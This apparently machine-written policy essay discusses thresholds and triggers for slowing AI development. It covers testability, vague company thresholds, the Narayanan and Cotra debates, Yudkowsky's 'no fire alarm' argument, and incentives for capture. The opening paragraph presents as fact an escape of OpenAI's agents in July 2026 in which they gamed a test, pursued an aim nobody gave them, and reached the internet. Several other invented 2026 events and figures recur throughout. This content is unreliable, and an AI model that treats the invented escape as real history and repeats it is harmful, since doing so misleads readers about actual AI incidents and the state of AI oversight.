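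Barnett and colleagues do make one testable prediction. They expect a long middle stage in which AI, like a large company such as Microsoft, can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. They also expect developers to notice and correct problems during that stage. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looks like an early example. Barnett and colleagues could say that the agents were gaming a test, a fault they had already called a plausible risk, and that OpenAI tightened its security after limited harm. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the agents pursued an aim nobody had given them, and that another model reached the internet two months after the repairs. Because the incident fits both theories, the charge of unfalsifiability applies to some extent to both.

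The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a related complaint about P(doom), the probability someone gives to AI destroying humanity. It contrasts this number with a calculation by John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could repeat Graunt's calculation from the same records, but no such records exist for the end of humanity. This is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's proposed cap of 1% existential risk a month, because the cap is itself a probability of this kind.

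### How an untestable fear can support a testable threshold

Most thresholds are not probabilities. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still check whether a training run took more than 10^26 operations. A trigger combines two claims:

1. The named observation has occurred.
2. When it occurs, the danger is great enough to justify the response.

Only the second claim may depend on a theory of catastrophe. The first can be as easy to test as a speed limit.

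A company could promise to stop training when its model wins a chess tournament, and anyone could verify the win, but it wouldn't be a good reason to stop. The claim that a threshold is a good reason to slow down also needs evidence, and researchers can gather some of it before a catastrophe. If the argument from response time is right, safeguards fall further behind as models improve faster. A company could test this by counting its known but unfixed security flaws and its unfinished safety tests each time a new model arrived. If the backlog stayed the same while development sped up, the case for a rate trigger would be much weaker. If it grew, even people who reject all of Yudkowsky and Soares's views would have a reason to slow down.

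### Vague thresholds

To see whether a threshold is too vague, it helps to ask what would show that a company has not crossed it.

| Threshold | What would show that nobody has crossed it |
|---|---|
| California's 10^26 operations | A count of the operations used |
| The smallpox trial | Students fail even with the AI's help |
| Anthropic's doubled pace | Progress stays well below double, or AI is clearly not the cause |
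| OpenAI's fivefold pace | Hard to say, because a "generational" improvement has no fixed size |
| Google DeepMind's "substantially accelerating" pace | No acceleration at all, measured from a year the company has not named |

Amodei's condition for stopping altogether, which Lifland quotes, is even vaguer. Amodei doesn't say what would change Anthropic's mind about whether AI can be built safely, so outsiders can't tell how close the company is to stopping.

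Arvind Narayanan argues that true progress "is not measurable as it happens" and becomes clear only in retrospect, an objection that better wording of a threshold would not remove. In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI does. Narayanan responded that handing tasks to AI is different from automating them, that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that even that need not produce faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code and ship products moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their customers are better off. In science, researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures.

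If that is right, nobody can test a trigger based on true progress in time to act on it. The objection is weaker against a trigger based on a named measure, such as the growth of METR's time horizon. Even if such a measure is a poor guide to the value of AI, it could still show how often a safety team will have to deal with models that can do new things. But the objection is a good reason to distrust thresholds based on the share of work that AI does.

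Cotra also pointed out in the 2025 conversation that an AI's score on such measures can fall because people have started using it. One proposed milestone was the share of reported software problems on the site GitHub that AI solves instead of people. Suppose AI can solve half of 1,000 reported problems. Programmers soon start using it to fix problems of that kind before anyone reports them, so only the 500 that AI can't solve are still reported. Its score falls from 50% to zero although it is as capable as before. Cotra and Narayanan agreed that running a company raises the same difficulty, because an AI good at business would have to compete with people using the same AI. A fixed set of old tasks, such as Anthropic's test based on problems its engineers have already solved, avoids this difficulty.

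Narayanan would rather regulate closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. He thinks this is a more important and practical target than compute, superintelligence or harm, and he welcomed OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. He accepts extensive automation as long as there are "enough touch points for oversight". A regulator could make "enough" testable by listing the decisions that a person must make, and be able to explain, between one model and the next.

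Narayanan's own position is also hard to test. His and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) called the core of this thesis "a very weak claim", almost tautological to many readers. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending the thesis "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. This qualification is reasonable, but it exempts the case that rate triggers are for, so a person could accept the whole thesis and still want a trigger in case such a discontinuity occurs.

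### Thresholds that move

People on both sides revise their thresholds. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee friendly, capable language models, then claimed that their theory had always allowed for them. Critics of the companies have a more concrete complaint, because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause as the relevant threshold approached.

A revision can be honest. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) explains why AI achievements so often look less impressive once they happen. People are unsure how hard each task is, so the impressive tasks that machines do first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned a little about progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most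 kinds of mental work) and a lot about how well a machine could play chess without it.

The same thing can happen to a capability threshold. When Claude Mythos Preview beat the human benchmarks on Anthropic's research tasks, either AI had become able to speed up research greatly or the tasks were a poor test of that ability. Anthropic had to choose between these explanations after it had seen the result. A better policy would settle in advance what to do if a test proves too easy. For example, Anthropic could treat the threshold as crossed until a harder test showed otherwise, much as it did for biological weapons in 2025.

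The direction and timing of a revision also matter. When Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder, he made his own threshold for alarm easier to reach. A company that raises a threshold just before reaching it deserves more suspicion, even if its reasons are good.

### Observations that would change minds

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far away, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. An unexpected breakthrough on the schemas came within months, though it fell short of 80%. Yudkowsky thought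 the silence was more revealing than the answers, because people who are sure what AI will be unable to do in ten years should easily be able to name something it will be unable to do in two.

Narayanan did better when Cotra questioned him in April 2025. He named several observations that would change his views:

- An agent could reliably do something like plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He said this would be "super convincing".
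- Training on games and simulations could carry over to open-ended tasks in the real world.
- A general-purpose assistant that could send emails and book flights could work well enough, within a year or two, that he would want to use it.
- Attackers could gain more than defenders as AI got better at hacking, which would suggest a level of capability at which to consider "where to apply the brakes".
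- AI companies could start letting their own systems act as team leaders, decide what to buy and move significant amounts of money.

The last two are close to being triggers. To measure the balance between attack and defence, Narayanan wanted regular contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems had to attack and defend within seconds. The US defence research agency DARPA ended it in 2016. Without a similar contest, the hacking abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 show that attackers have better tools, but not whether defenders have gained as much. The last observation has come closer to being met, since Anthropic counts Claude as leading about a quarter of its research. But Claude does so under supervision, and Narayanan was asking about broad deference.

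Cotra thought the important question was how much experience an AI needs to learn each new job. If it needs billions of examples each time, harms will appear in small forms first and people can respond. If it needs only a few, as a person does, the world may have very little warning. Cotra found no good test of this, partly because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on.

A debate in November 2026 shows why agreeing on predictions can still leave a dispute open. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay with two others and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. He expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.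 Anyone can check these predictions, but they don't distinguish his view from Kokotajlo's, because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Waiting for the outcome is a poor way to settle the argument. Suppose an observer starts undecided between them and takes Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%. If no explosion happens, the observer should be about 62% confident in Erdil's view, since that outcome was 80% likely on his view and 50% likely on Kokotajlo's. If one happens, the observer should be about 71% confident in Kokotajlo's view, but by then it would be too late to use that knowledge.

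It would be better to watch the cause that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about, which is AI's ability to keep improving AI rapidly with a fixed supply of computing power and data. Kokotajlo thinks this is possible. Erdil doubts that the loop would run long enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months, a twentyfold acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their historical rate, and that more computing power did not explain it. This is some evidence for Kokotajlo's view, but it is also consistent with a loop that soon runs out. Erdil would have to reconsider if the pace kept rising at a company whose computing power stayed level, and Kokotajlo would have to if the pace there levelled off.

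Patel had expected more of an argument. The guests' forecasts differed, but both thought that even the lower probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

### The case that no alarm will come

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky objects for the opposite reason to the sceptics. He thinks signs of danger will appear but will never persuade enough people in time.

He starts from a psychology experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room, and five of the eight groups did nothing. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10%. Nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone stays calm and sees the others staying calm. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. Everyone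 hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky says the warning signs from AI will always be open to dispute: "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". Even the best-informed people often fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Everyone outside the leading project knows even less. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), for example, answers a reader's comment on Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030. The reader uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. The reader may be right about that and still know little about a laboratory's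 unreleased models.

Yudkowsky was criticising people who were waiting for some unspecified future event before starting alignment research, and who had no "worked table of timed responses". A trigger is an entry in such a table, so his essay is a stronger argument against having no trigger than against setting one early. An alarm can also be created deliberately. As one reader of the essay noted, people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If governments and companies agreed on a threshold and rehearsed the response, announcing that it had been crossed could give people permission to act even while experts still disagreed about the danger.

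The events of 2026 support both views. The July attack served as a kind of alarm inside the industry, and by September the heads of several rival companies were willing to call publicly for a slowdown, but governments did not follow. When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its own threshold, it was still evaluating the implications. Crossing a published threshold did not make everyone slow down, because hardly anyone had agreed beforehand to do so.

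MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion: "You can either act despite that, or not act." Some campaigners now conclude from this that AI development should stop immediately. They argue that nobody knows which capabilities will be dangerous or how suddenly they will appear. They add that stopping takes time, because the United States would first have to decide to stop, then reach agreement with China, then bring in everyone else. Meanwhile, AI companies grow richer and the world grows more dependent on them.

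If it takes three months to confirm that a model has met a trigger and another year to arrange a slowdown, models gain 17.5 points on Epoch AI's index in the meantime, at a pace of 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September. To stop progress at that level, the trigger would have had to go off at 148.5, just below the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If the pace had doubled during the delay, it would have had to go off at 131, about the level of the best models of mid-2024.

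This objection is strong if no response to the trigger has been prepared, but weaker if one is ready. If governments had already negotiated the agreement and could begin within a month of confirmation, the four-month delay would mean fewer than five points of further progress at the present pace. Stopping immediately avoids the delay only if governments will agree to it without further evidence, and so far they have refused even a slowdown.

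### Who gains from a slowdown

In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they are meant to restrain. The accusation spread when Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower development in September 2026. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation reprinted by EconoTimes, lists several ways a slowdown might help the leading companies. It could delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The companies could also focus on profits and blame safety if their models stopped improving.

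Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, likewise suggests that spending billions to build the most capable model may not be the best way to win customers. That could well be true, and it would make slowing down easier for the companies. The suggestion that they needed an excuse for a plateau looks much weaker now that Epoch AI's September results have shown no slowdown and METR has found that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

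Governments have also made accusations. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI and refused to slow down because China would catch up. The Chinese government dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The two governments are reacting to different parts of the plan. Slower American development would shrink the American lead, while Amodei's proposed limits on chip exports would hold China back. Amodei wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, which gives China good reason to doubt that the plan is about restraint. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

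AI companies also gain from loosening thresholds that would bind them, and they judge for themselves whether they have crossed one. Critics of the thresholds have interests too. Mechanize's business depends on continued automation, and its essay opens by noting that opponents say the company's work will destroy the world.

A threshold can be right even if someone profits from it. A locksmith who warns that a lock is broken stands to gain from the repair, but the customer can still try the door. A motive should affect only how much weight people give to statements they can't check. The following invented figures show how this works when a company announces that it has crossed a threshold.

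| Who makes the judgement | Chance of announcing a crossing if it happened | Chance of announcing one if it did not | What an announcement is worth | What silence is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that would lose by announcing | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 for a crossing | 1.9 to 1 against |
| A company that would gain by announcing | 95% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 for a crossing | 10 to 1 against |
| An outsider with no stake | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 for a crossing | 9 to 1 against |

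Anthropic's announcement in November doesn't fit neatly into either of the first two rows. Meeting the threshold brings extra scrutiny, but investors may also like to hear that a company's AI is speeding up its research. Outsiders can't tell which motive was stronger, so METR's separate measurement was worth much more than the announcement alone.

### Designs that depend less on good motives

The charge of capture is easier to judge by looking at whom each rule would burden most. Amodei's waiting period would mainly affect companies with the most capable new models, including his own. A company that is still catching up might not have to wait at all, so the rule is hard to explain as an attempt to keep rivals out. Costly licences and limits on chip exports are different, because they fall most heavily on competitors that are short of money or chips. A government could adopt the waiting period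 and reject the export limits, whatever it thinks of Amodei's reasons for proposing both.

Having outsiders measure progress addresses the suspicion that companies misreport their own. Evaluators need access to unreleased models and internal research records, and the freedom to publish what they find. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed that access alone isn't enough. A law could require companies to give access to evaluators they neither choose nor pay.

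A company has less room to pick a convenient answer if it publishes the scale, baseline and period of measurement before it has the results. Anthropic had no such rule for Claude Mythos Preview, so its choice of breakpoint mattered more than its honesty. Publishing the rule first also protects a company that decides in good faith that it has not crossed a threshold.

When a response is automatic, a company has no later chance to give way. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing a serious security alert leaves little time for anyone to argue that the work is too valuable to interrupt. But if a measurement automatically triggers a disruptive response, people have a stronger reason to influence the measurement, as Karnofsky saw at Anthropic. A company that makes its response automatic therefore has more need of outsiders to do the measuring. The response should also be limited enough that the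 company can tolerate some false alarms, or the company will look for a way to repeal it.

It is harder to design a threshold that works despite international rivalry. John Strand, who runs a computer security firm, told TechRadar that he had suspected the companies' calls for a slowdown were "purely performative", then decided it almost didn't matter, because the United States and China both have enormous incentives to keep going. If only a country's own companies measure their progress, the other government can't check that they have slowed down. Each government would need inspectors it trusted in the other country, or a way to measure progress there remotely.
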